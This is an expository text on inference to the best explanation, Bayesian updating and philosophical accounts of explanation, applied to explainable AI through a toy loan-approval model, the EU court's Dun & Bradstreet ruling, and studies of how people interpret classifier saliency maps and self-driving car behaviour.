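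When several explanations are about equally good, it may be safer to accept only what they have in common. Dellsén's example is the origin of life. The leading hypothesis is that life began with RNA, but its main rivals propose other nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes RNA and DNA. We might therefore infer that life began with some nucleic acid without deciding which. This protects against picking the wrong hypothesis, but not against all of the hypotheses being wrong.

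### IBE and probability

Many philosophers describe scientific reasoning in terms of probabilities. *Bayesians* represent a person's confidence in each hypothesis as a number between 0 and 1. The probability before a new piece of evidence is the *prior*, and the probability after it is the *posterior*. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes's theorem connects them:

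posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ overall probability of the evidence

Suppose a friend of the refused loan applicant tries to work out the bank's rule from outside. The friend considers three hypotheses and assumes that one of them is true. The first is that income alone decides (prior 0.5). The second, which is the true rule, is that the bank requires both a high income and either low debt or a permanent job (0.3). The third is that age decides (0.2).

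The friend then hears that the bank has refused a second applicant, who has a high income, high debt and a temporary job. If income alone decided, the bank should have approved this loan, so the refusal would be a mistake, and its likelihood is 0.05. The mixed rule requires a refusal, so the likelihood under that rule is 0.95, again allowing for mistakes. The friend doesn't know the applicant's age, so the likelihood under the age hypothesis is 0.5.

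| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior with a bonus of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Mixed rule | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Age | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The three products add up to 0.41, the overall probability of the refusal, and dividing each by 0.41 gives the posteriors. After this one refusal, the hypothesis that was initially the most probable is now the least probable.

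None of these steps involves explanation, so supporters of IBE have to say where it comes in. Lipton and Jonathan Weisberg thought explanatory virtues should help set the prior probabilities. The friend might have given "income alone" the highest prior because it is the simplest rule. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a neighbour who sees no connection between explanation and truth might happen to choose the same priors, or might favour the best explanation even more strongly. It is unclear what, if anything, this neighbour should do differently.

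Other philosophers, such as Leah Henderson, argue that people need no special instruction to favour better explanations. If people choose their priors in a natural way, better explanations, such as those with greater scope, will usually come out as more probable anyway. Critics can still ask what makes a choice of priors natural.

Dellsén prefers to treat IBE as a shortcut for people who can't do all the Bayesian calculations. In an example from Okasha, a doctor thinks an injured child has either pulled a muscle or torn a ligament. She favours the torn ligament, because children of that age seldom pull muscles and because the symptoms are just what a torn ligament would produce. Her first reason concerns the priors and her second concerns the likelihoods, so she reaches the same ranking as a Bayesian would, without using numbers.

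William Roche and Sober have argued that explanation is irrelevant as evidence. On their view, once someone has taken account of the refusal, learning that the mixed rule would explain it should not raise the rule's probability any further. This does not refute the accounts just described, because in those accounts people use explanation to set or estimate the probabilities, not as further evidence.

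### Douven's bonus

Van Fraassen thought that IBE could make a difference to Bayesian reasoning only by giving the best explanation extra probability, and that this would be irrational. Igor Douven accepts the first part and denies the second. He has proposed a rule that adds a bonus to the best explanation:

new probability = (prior × likelihood + bonus) ÷ the sum of the same quantity for all the hypotheses

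The bonus is zero for every hypothesis except the one that best explains the evidence, which in the loan example is the mixed rule. A bonus of 0.05 raises its product from 0.285 to 0.335 and the total to 0.46, so its probability becomes 0.73 instead of 0.70. The probabilities of the other two hypotheses fall slightly.

Van Fraassen argues that anyone who follows such a rule can be trapped by a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Suppose the friend plans to use Douven's rule and has not yet heard the bank's second decision. A bookmaker pays the friend £695 for a promise to pay £1,000 if the mixed rule is true, and they agree to cancel the deal if the bank approves the loan. This looks fair, because the friend thinks that the mixed rule would have a probability of 0.695 given a refusal. But after a refusal, the friend will use Douven's rule to get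 a probability of 0.728 and will think it fair to pay £728 to get out of the promise, losing £33. The bookmaker adds a side bet on the bank's decision, in which the friend wins about £19.50 if the bank refuses and loses about £13.50 if it approves. This is also fair, since the friend puts the chance of refusal at 0.41. Whatever the bank decides, the friend loses about £13.50 overall.

Douven replies that such bookmakers are rare and that the risk may be worth taking. He ran computer simulations in which agents estimated a coin's bias by tossing it many times. The best explanation was whichever available hypothesis came closest to the results so far. After 681 heads in 1,000 tosses, for example, the best explanation might be that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Agents that used Douven's rule became confident of the true hypothesis much faster than agents that followed Bayes's theorem,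 but they also became confident of false ones more often.

Douven's own entry on abduction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these results as a good answer to van Fraassen. It also mentions experiments in which people's judgements departed from Bayes's theorem in a similar direction. Dellsén is more doubtful, because outside coin tossing it is often unclear which explanation is best. New evidence may also require an expensive experiment, so a premature conclusion could last a long time. Most philosophers who combine IBE with probabilities do not give the best explanation a bonus.

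### If the true rule was never listed

The friend in the example was lucky to have thought of the mixed rule. Suppose the friend had thought only of income and age, with priors in the same proportion as before, about 0.71 and 0.29. After the second refusal, the income explanation falls to 0.20 and the age explanation rises to 0.80. The friend is now fairly sure that the bank decides by age, which the model doesn't take as an input. Douven's bonus would make this worse by raising the age explanation to 0.84, because it is now the best one on the list.

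The friend could more cautiously set aside a probability of 0.3 for "some other rule". But nobody can say how likely a refusal would be under an unspecified rule. If that likelihood were 0, the probability of the age rule would still be 0.80, and if it were 1, the probability would be about 0.24. The friend can't choose between these figures without knowing more about the other possible rules.

The comparison between the two listed hypotheses is more reliable, since age is four times as probable as income alone whatever number the friend chooses. This supports Dellsén's view that IBE is better at ranking hypotheses than at showing how probable they are. It is less favourable to Kuipers, who would infer that the better explanation, age, is closer to the truth. The income hypothesis is surely closer, because the bank does refuse everyone with a low income.

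More cases could reveal the problem. Suppose the friend hears of two applicants of the same age, both with high incomes and high debts, and only the one with a permanent job gets a loan. Neither income nor age would explain the difference. The probabilities of the two hypotheses would still add up to 1, so the friend would have to notice that both had made the new evidence very unlikely. The friend could then look for another difference between the applicants, which might suggest that the job matters.

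## Explanation and understanding

Inferring the best explanation requires some idea of what makes a hypothesis an explanation. The calculation gave Douven's bonus to the mixed rule for best explaining the second refusal, but it did not show what explaining a refusal involves beyond making it probable. The bank's model approves a loan only if income is high and either debt is low or the job is permanent, and it has refused someone with a low income, high debt and a temporary job. Philosophers have given several accounts of explanation, which differ on what the bank would have to provide to explain this refusal.

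### Deriving the refusal from a law

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain a fact is to deduce it from at least one law of nature and a description of the circumstances. The premises must be true, and the deduction must depend on the law. For example, a steel rail gets longer on a hot day because steel expands when heated and the rail has heated up. Hempel later also allowed laws that make the fact highly probable rather than certain. He would still have rejected the geological theory as an explanation of the earthquake, because it gave the earthquake only a 0.1% chance.

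The bank could come close to this by giving the applicant its rule and the three entries on the form, since the refusal follows from them. But the rule is not a law of nature, and the bank could replace it at any time. A strict follower of Hempel would have to start from the laws of physics and the state of the bank's computer. That deduction would be even longer than the arithmetic inside a neural network and no more enlightening.

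Some deductions from laws also fail to explain anything. Given the height of the sun, we can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, if the bank's model refuses somebody with low debt, we can deduce from the rule that this person has a low income, but the refusal doesn't explain the income. Other deductions include irrelevant facts. No one with a low income and brown eyes gets a loan, so we can deduce that a brown-eyed applicant with a low income will be refused, but eye colour doesn't help explain the refusal.

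### Changing one thing at a time

James Woodward's account, from a 2003 book, deals with both problems. He thinks an explanation shows how the fact would have changed under interventions on other things. An intervention changes one thing in a way that can affect the outcome only through that thing. Sawing the top off a flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow by moving a lamp doesn't change the pole. Changing the applicant's eye colour wouldn't change the refusal.

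The simplest version of this test gives an odd result for the refused applicant. No single change to the form would reverse the refusal, so the test implies that nothing on the form explains it. Woodward therefore lets us change one entry while holding others at values they don't actually have. If we set the job to permanent, raising the income turns the refusal into an approval, so the income matters. He wants an explanation to give a pattern of answers to what-if questions, and a single counterfactual gives only one answer.

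Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss an objection by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues that counterfactual explanations show what would have to be different but not how to bring it about. These explanations usually treat a model's inputs as independent, although a person's income, for example, affects their savings. One promotion might bring the applicant both higher pay and a permanent contract, or the applicant might have to get them separately. The explanation of the model's decision would be the same in both cases, but what it means for the applicant in practice depends on causes outside the model.

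### Looking for the mechanism

Many philosophers of biology and neuroscience think that explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism: the parts that produce it, what each part does, and how they work together. For example, we can explain how the heart pumps blood by describing its chambers and valves and the order in which they move. On this account, the bank has to explain more than it does on Woodward's, if Woodward's is applied only to the form and the decision. A program that checks income first and one that checks debt and the job first give the same answer to every what-if question about the form, but the bank would have to say which program it ran in order to describe the mechanism.

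Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, apply this distinction to XAI tools. LIME can produce a plausible story, such as that pointy ears made an image classifier answer "cat", but this doesn't guarantee that the classifier represents ears internally. Tools for examining a network's internals may find a unit that responds to pointy ears without showing that it affects the answer. Budding and Zednik want explanations that reproduce the system's behaviour and identify internal parts that people can intervene on. They suggest splitting a complex ability into simpler ones until each matches a part of the network, and they thought mechanistic interpretability was beginning to do this.

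An engineer repairing the bank's program would need to know the order of its checks, but the applicant probably wouldn't, because the order doesn't affect who gets a loan.

### Why this rather than that?

Van Fraassen, the critic of IBE, built this dependence on the questioner into his account. He argued in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that such questions contain a contrast, often unspoken. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam rather than Eve ate it, why he ate an apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. These questions have different answers. Since the questioner's interests also help determine which answers are relevant, van Fraassen denied that explaining something well is a sign that a theory is true.

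Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that this leaves too much to the questioner. If any kind of relevance will do, an astrologer can explain a death by the positions of the planets. Lipton's account of contrastive explanation is stricter. He thought that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. He called this the difference condition.

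The second refused applicant had a high income, high debt and a temporary job. One colleague with a high income, high debt and a permanent job got a loan, so the job explains why the bank approved that colleague rather than the applicant. Another colleague got a loan with a high income, low debt and a temporary job. Here the debt explains the difference, since both people had temporary jobs. The correct explanation of the model's single decision about the applicant therefore depends on which colleague the applicant is compared with.

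The first applicant, by contrast, cannot isolate a single cause by comparing themselves with a successful applicant, because everyone who got a loan differs from them in income and at least one other respect.

Lipton thought that people also use contrasts to discover causes. Semmelweis asked why more women died in one maternity division than in the other, so he could ignore everything the two divisions had in common. This is a good reason to prefer contrastive questions when a suitable comparison is available, but a bank's customer usually knows only their own case.

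### Must an explanation be true?

A *potential explanation* is a hypothesis that would explain a fact if it were true, and an actual explanation is one that is also true. People who use IBE compare potential explanations and conclude that the best one is actual. Hempel, Woodward and Lipton all required an actual explanation to be true. Yet scientists often seem to gain understanding from models they know to be false. A standard model of gases treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another, but it still helps people understand why squeezing a gas raises its pressure.

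Many XAI tools produce a simple model of a complicated one. Suppose the bank's rule were too complicated to read, and a tool summarised it as "approve if income is high, otherwise refuse". This summary gives the same decision as the real rule for seven of the eight possible kinds of applicant. It is wrong only about people with a high income, high debt and a temporary job.

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that nobody should rely on such summaries for high-stakes decisions. If a summary matched the black box in every case, the bank could replace the black box with it. Otherwise, the summary is wrong about some people, and a customer who sees only the summary can't tell which. Rudin recommends using a model that people can read instead. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) reports that she thinks simple models are often about as accurate as neural networks, although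 many developers see a real loss of accuracy in tasks such as translation and image recognition. Her advice looks sound for a short form with entries like income and debt.

Fleisher defends explanations of black boxes against what he calls the rationalization objection. Critics say that a tool such as LIME works quite differently from the model it is supposed to explain and sometimes gives different outputs, so it offers only a rationalization. Fleisher replies that the same is true of idealized scientific models. An idealized model of a gas doesn't work like a gas and makes some wrong predictions, but it gives genuine understanding. He concludes that a tool can help people understand a black box even if it isn't perfectly accurate and works differently inside.

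This answers the claim that summaries can never explain, but a particular summary may still fail to explain a particular refusal. A physicist knows roughly when the simple gas model breaks down, for example at very high pressure. The refused applicant doesn't know where the summary breaks down, and needs it in exactly the case where it does. If they raise their income but keep the debt and the temporary job, they become the one kind of applicant about whom the summary is wrong. The summary correctly identifies one sufficient cause of the refusal, but it is wrong as advice on how to get a loan.

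In *SIDEs* (2024), the philosopher Emily Sullivan proposed a way to separate useful idealizations from deceptive explanations. She found that the leading feature attribution methods and counterfactual explanations often fail to meet standards from the natural sciences, and she suggested remedies. Her result makes Fleisher's comparison a weaker defence of the tools people actually use.

Andrés Páez went further than Fleisher in one respect. In a 2019 paper calling for a "pragmatic turn" in XAI, he argued that researchers should begin with what it is for a particular person to understand a model, and choose methods that suit that person's purposes. He was willing to relax the demand that explanations be true, because he thought it could not be met for many machine learning models. In his view, approximate models are the best way to understand a black box as a whole.

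Páez is right that an explanation for a regulator may be useless to a customer. But if explanations didn't have to be true at all, we couldn't distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding, which a neat falsehood can also produce. A reasonable compromise is to require an explanation to be true about whatever affects the question, and let it simplify the rest. The one-line summary would then be acceptable to a manager who wants to know the reason for most of the bank's refusals, but not to the applicant.

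### The link between the model and the world

So far the aim has been to understand a model, but scientists more often want to use a model to understand something else, such as a disease. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to this is *link uncertainty*, rather than the complexity of a neural network. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

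One of Sullivan's examples is a network that detects skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so the link is fairly secure even though the network is opaque. Another network guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. It might be responding to the shape of the face, as its makers proposed, or to grooming and the choice of picture. Without evidence to decide between these, the network's success doesn't explain anything about sexual orientation. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, describes Sullivan as comparing such networks with toy models. On this view, until research reduces the uncertainty, the network provides only a potential explanation, which is an account of how the phenomenon could come about.

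Sullivan's argument works better for some kinds of understanding than for others. A doctor with a reliable but opaque network may have good reason to believe that some visible feature of a mole indicates cancer. But to explain a diagnosis, the doctor also has to know what that feature is, so opacity still matters. Sullivan's argument does show that making the network transparent would not be enough for understanding.

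The loan model is a clear case because its rule is completely known. It counts a temporary job against people with high debt. This may be because temporary workers with high debt really are less likely to repay, or because the bank's past data came from a town where one large employer of temporary workers closed. Someone who knew every step of the program still couldn't tell which explanation was right. Huang and Grote mention a similar failure in a real model, whose developers used the cost of patients' health care to measure how much care the patients needed. People could have understood that model's calculations perfectly and still drawn the wrong conclusion about who was ill.

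### The right to an explanation in EU law

European law now requires some companies to explain automated decisions, so courts have had to decide what counts as an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions made entirely by computer. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts two positions from 2017. One was that the GDPR promised only general information about how a system works, since the phrase about explaining a particular decision is in the preamble, which isn't binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought this framed the question wrongly, because the law's rights had to be read together.

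The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, the firm said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

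An expert advising the Vienna court handling the case recommended that Dun & Bradstreet disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended that the firm list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. This is close to what Hempel would have wanted, since CK could have derived her score from the formula and the facts.

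The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The firm also could not excuse itself by pointing to the complexity of the calculation. The court added that the Vienna judges might find it enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

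That suggestion is very like Woodward's account, and rather like the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed with the GDPR in mind. The demand for an intelligible form fits Páez's concern with the person receiving the explanation, but the word "actually" makes it hard to follow his suggestion of abandoning truth. A summary could presumably leave out minor steps, but it should not describe a different procedure, as "equal weighting" may have done.

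The court also dealt with a contrastive question. CK could reasonably ask why the firm had treated her as a bad risk when her reported score was very good. The court held that if the two results did differ, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer can see. The judgment rules out the Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

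Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a separate right to people significantly affected by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems. They can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right at issue in CK's case, this right applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated.

### What current methods can supply

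Counterfactual explanations, which describe the kind of variation the Court of Justice had in mind, are easy to produce, but *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that they may reveal very little. The paper considers someone who knows only what general type of model the bank uses. After learning one decision, this person can rule out every model of that type that would have decided differently. After receiving an explanation, they can also rule out every remaining model that would not have produced the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation *informative* if it makes the remaining models less complex as a group, by a standard measure of how well a group of models can fit random noise.

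The toy model does well on a rough version of this test. Its three inputs can each take two values, so there are eight kinds of applicant and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The refusal rules out half of them, leaving 128. Suppose the bank adds that the applicant would have got the loan with a high income and a permanent job, and that no single change would have been enough. The applicant then knows the model's decision in five of the eight cases, which leaves only 2³ = 8 rules.

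When a real model has continuous inputs, knowing its output at a few points reveals almost nothing about its output elsewhere. Günther and colleagues show that, in general, counterfactual explanations are not informative about smooth functions and SHAP scores are not informative about decision trees. Both become informative if the person also knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its output can't change too quickly or that the tree has few levels. The bank could instead guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant. A counterfactual may still be true, and useful to someone who can make exactly the change it describes, but few people can change their bank balance and nothing else.

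Some of the same researchers propose a remedy in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). In their example, a bank advises a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that $15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earning a little more. Neither assumption follows from the counterfactual. An *explanation card* would add the range of changes for which the advice remains valid. On a card for a model that the researchers trained on German credit data, the advice is to save at least 100 Deutschmarks, and it holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a current account, a condition few applicants would guess.

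A card can help someone get the next loan, but it is less useful for contesting the first decision, even though the court considered contesting decisions the main purpose of the GDPR right. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain why in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved an almost identical applicant. If the two deserve the same treatment, the model has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake might be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a tool that looks for conditions sufficient for a decision. Even when people's intuitions about fair treatment are correct, these tools show only that the model has made an error in this case or a similar one.

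Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. The first is evidence that the bank used wrong information about the applicant. The second is relevant information that the model never considered, such as a signed offer of a permanent job. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank retrained its model 100 times with different arbitrary choices, and 30 of the resulting models approved the applicant. A model picked at random from the 100 would then have at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. The chance would be 30% if refusal is the right decision and 70% if approval is. The researchers argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to such evidence. Such a right would go well beyond what the Court of Justice required of Dun & Bradstreet, and they admit that providing the evidence could be expensive for lenders and expose company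 secrets.

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals in cases of discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" gives an applicant a strong reason to demand a review, even if some other change would have been smaller. But it doesn't help the applicant plan a new application, so the same counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. A company could also choose to reveal only the harmless counterfactuals. Checking each forbidden characteristic separately isn't enough, because a model might reject a black woman whom it would have accepted only if she had been both white and a man. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

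They propose letting people choose a limited number of counterfactuals to test, and Freiesleben and colleagues suggest something similar. In the toy model, three more tests would show which of the eight remaining rules is right. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are over a million possible applicants, so a customer with only a handful of tests would first have to guess what might have caused the refusal.

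## The person who asks why

A bank customer who guesses why they were refused is already trying to explain the refusal, whatever the bank tells them. Hoffman, Miller and Clancey (2022) argue in *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads* that XAI should start from this activity. They write that much of the research assumes that a system produces an explanation, the user understands it, and the user's performance then improves. They propose Peirce's abduction as a better model. According to Miller's summary of their claim in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), people who want to know why a system produced an output reason abductively from the moment they start using it, whether or not it has any explanation tools.

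If so, whoever reads a tool's output already has a suspicion and will treat the output as evidence for or against it. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) had already gone further in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, arguing that no statement or image is an explanation in itself, because explaining is an activity, usually one in which both sides ask questions. They expected limited value from systems that simply hand explanations to users.

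These claims about what people do could be wrong. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), an earlier review by several of the same researchers, listed the idea that explaining is abductive inference as one hypothesis among several.

### A toaster and five steps

Suppose an image classifier, a program that names what a photograph shows, labels a picture of a toaster "quill". Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller pieced together a five-step model from Peirce's scattered remarks. The model describes how a puzzled user would deal with this error.

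First the user *observes* something surprising, here the label. Next the user *generates* one or more candidate explanations. The classifier may have responded to the feather pattern on a tea towel behind the toaster. Or someone may have attached the wrong list of names to the classifier's outputs, so that it prints "quill" whenever it recognises a toaster.

The third step is to *judge the plausibility* of the candidates by looking for evidence. The user could crop out the towel and run the classifier again. If the label changes to "toaster", the towel becomes the better explanation, because a faulty list would have produced "quill" again. The user can then *resolve* the matter by adopting the towel hypothesis. The last step is to *extend* the explanation to new cases. The resolution stays tentative, because if a toaster on a bare table is also labelled "quill", the user has to look for another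 explanation.

Peirce's 1903 schema covers only the first two steps and ends with a suspicion. The later steps include what he called deduction and induction, and the fourth step is closer to Harman's inference to the best explanation. The model therefore describes a whole inquiry, and someone could carry out parts of it without reasoning abductively in either Peirce's or Harman's narrower sense.

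The model is also very permissive. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the person making the judgement in the third step may consider whether a cause was necessary or sufficient, and may use probabilities, but need not do either. They accept that a single explanation can come to someone in a flash, as Peirce said, though they think abduction more often involves comparing several. It is hard to imagine a user whose behaviour would contradict the whole model, so evidence for or against it has to concern particular steps.

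The user may be trying to explain something other than the AI system. Miller distinguishes two lines of reasoning in someone who uses a decision aid. A doctor wants to know which disease would explain a patient's symptoms, and may also want to know which inputs and calculations led the software to suggest a particular disease. The doctor could reason abductively about the patient without wondering about the software. The claim about XAI concerns only reasoning about the software.

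### Data and frames

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed a similar account of *sensemaking*, their term for how experts understand confusing situations. In their data/frame model, a frame is a person's working idea of what is going on or how something works, and the data are what the person observes and infers. The data may lead the person to adjust or abandon the frame, but the frame also determines what the person notices and looks for next. Hoffman and colleagues see this loop as the main difference between the model and their own five steps, which read more like a story with a beginning and an end.

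In the toaster example, someone who assumes that a classifier recognises objects by their outlines will inspect the toaster's outline and may never consider the towel. Someone who knows that classifiers can pick up on anything that was common in their training pictures will look at the whole photograph. Both go through the same five steps, but their frames influence which hypotheses they can generate and what evidence they will find.

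Plausibility depends on the frame too. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) analyses 23 cases in which people tried to understand complex situations. It describes people as building a story from one state of affairs to the next and checking whether each transition makes sense. In an example the paper takes from Louise Connell and Mark Keane, people readily accept that a bottle rolled off a shelf and smashed, but not that it rolled off and melted, because they have seen many things smash on floors and few melt.

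Few people have comparable experience of the inside of a neural network. It sounds reasonable that a feathery towel would make a classifier say "quill", because a feather might mislead a person in a hurry. The idea that a faint texture across the whole picture changed the label sounds less plausible, more like the melting bottle. Yet researchers have often changed a classifier's answer by altering pixels too slightly for people to notice. A user who judges plausibility by experience of people and kitchens can therefore reject the true explanation.

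### Cases of explaining

Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, examined 73 archived cases of explaining, with particular attention to complex systems and technologies, and derived two models from them. *Local explaining* deals with why a device did something surprising, and *global explaining* deals with how the device works. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), Hoffman, Miller and colleagues add that people often mixed the two, including particular incidents when explaining how a system worked and generalisations when explaining a single incident. They also conclude that people who receive an explanation actively try to fit it to what they already believe.

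This supports the first step, since surprise was a common reason for wanting an explanation, and it fits the idea that people explain things to themselves. But a collection of cases of explaining can't show how often people try to explain, because it leaves out anyone who sees a strange output and carries on. The 2023 paper says that some users don't care how a system works and just want to get on with their job. It also lists many reasons other than surprise for requesting an explanation, such as wanting to know what the system will do next or how to avoid its failures. A more defensible version of the claim is that people start looking for causes when an output surprises them and they have some reason to care.

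Experiments confirm that people can explain a surprise very easily. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave 62 people nine short problems about everyday matters. In one problem of this kind, people find it difficult to concentrate when they are worried, but a certain person is worried and still concentrating well. The researchers asked participants to explain the conflict, and all of them gave reasons without difficulty. About 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify changed the general rule, often by adding an exception, for example that people with good coping strategies can still concentrate. Only 17% questioned whether the person was worried.

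In a third experiment, Vasileiou and colleagues gave 60 people explanations and asked which of several specific beliefs they would now keep. In 67% of the usable answers, people changed more beliefs than they needed to. In the simplest problems, where one change would have removed the conflict, they made 2.14 on average. Similarly, a user who sees the classifier label one toaster "quill" may go beyond the evidence and stop trusting it with kettles.

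None of these problems involved AI, and the participants produced explanations because the researchers asked for them. The experiments show that people can carry out the second step quickly, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

### Comparing a heat map with one's own

The most precise theory of how users interpret an AI system's behaviour relies heavily on *projection*, the assumption that the system thinks as they do. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, apply the theory to saliency maps, which are heat maps showing the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's answer. They propose that people first expect the classifier to give the answer they would give themselves. People then compare the saliency map with the areas they would have pointed to in support of each possible answer, and shift their expectation towards the answer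 whose areas match best.

The theory uses Bayes's theorem. If x is the picture, e the saliency map and c a possible label, the probability that a person thinks the classifier chose c is:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ the sum of the same product for all the possible labels

The prior, P(c | x), is how likely the person thinks the label is before seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is how well the map fits the explanation the person would have given for that label:

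p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The similarity is 1 if the two maps highlight the same areas in the same proportions, and 0 if they don't overlap. The number λ determines how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. It is the only number that Yang and colleagues had to fit to people's answers.

In an invented example, someone looks at the toaster and gives "toaster" a prior of 0.8 and "quill" 0.2. The saliency map highlights the feathers on the towel. Its similarity is 0.2 to the area this person would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the area they would mark for a quill. If λ is 5, the map is about 20 times as likely under "quill" as under "toaster", which raises the probability of "quill" from 0.2 to 0.83.

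To test the theory, Yang and colleagues chose 89 pictures. A standard classifier had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants saw each picture with two labels, one of which was correct, and had to say which one the classifier had chosen. A group of 41 saw only the pictures, and the researchers used their answers as the priors. A second group of 46 also saw saliency maps. Two more groups, of 65 and 72, drew around the areas they considered important for one label or the other, and the researchers averaged these drawings to calculate the similarities.

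When guessing the classifier's answer without a map, people chose the correct label in 73% of trials, although the classifier had been right about only a third of the pictures. The maps raised the accuracy of people's guesses by about 14 percentage points where the classifier was wrong, but lowered it slightly where the classifier was right. For 33 of the 89 pictures, people guessed less accurately with the map than without it.

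The theory predicted this pattern well. Across the pictures, its predictions of how often people would guess the classifier's answer had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often they did. Yang and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and some of the match could have occurred even if nobody in the second group had used the maps, because the theory starts from the answers of people who had looked at the same pictures. In a comparison the researchers had planned, the full theory predicted answers better than a version with only the priors, reducing the mean squared error by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024), so people did take account of what the maps showed.

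The evidence for projection is weaker than it looks. Most people find these pictures easy to name, so someone who expects the classifier to agree with them will choose the correct label, and so will someone who thinks computers are usually right. The 73% figure could therefore reflect either projection or trust in computers. Pictures that people tend to misname would be more informative, because the two assumptions would lead to different guesses.

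Choosing a label because it would account for the map is a little like inference to the best explanation in form. But the researchers supplied both candidates, so participants did not have to think of any. The researchers also asked which label the classifier had chosen, while the owner of the toaster picture already knows the label and wants to know why the classifier chose it.

### The purposes of driverless cars

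When the system moves about in the world, people often explain its behaviour by its goals. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, made animated videos of 14 traffic situations, each 5 to 15 seconds long. In one, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child then runs out from behind a truck. The researchers showed 54 people seven videos each and asked for four written answers: what the blue car did, why it took those actions over others to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. They told half the group that the car was driving itself and the other half only that it was a car.

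A second group of 382 people rated the 986 usable answers to the last three requests, and each answer got five to seven ratings. They slightly preferred explanations that gave the car's purpose or the influences on it to answers about what would have changed its behaviour. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever request it answered. One of the best-rated explanations was that a car had stopped at a crossing to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe.

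The writers' beliefs about whether a human or a computer was driving had no detectable effect on the ratings or on how much purpose readers found in the explanations. But the raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car, so the result mainly concerns how people write explanations. It doesn't show that readers would judge the same sentence the same way if it were about a human driver.

Attributing a purpose can be a good abductive inference. The hypothesis that a car is trying to avoid pedestrians would explain why it stopped, and predicts that it would also have stopped or swerved if they had crossed further along. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that explanations that cite goals tend to remain valid when circumstances change. They add that people may speak this way for convenience, without believing that the machine has a mind, as when someone says that a car doesn't want to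 start.

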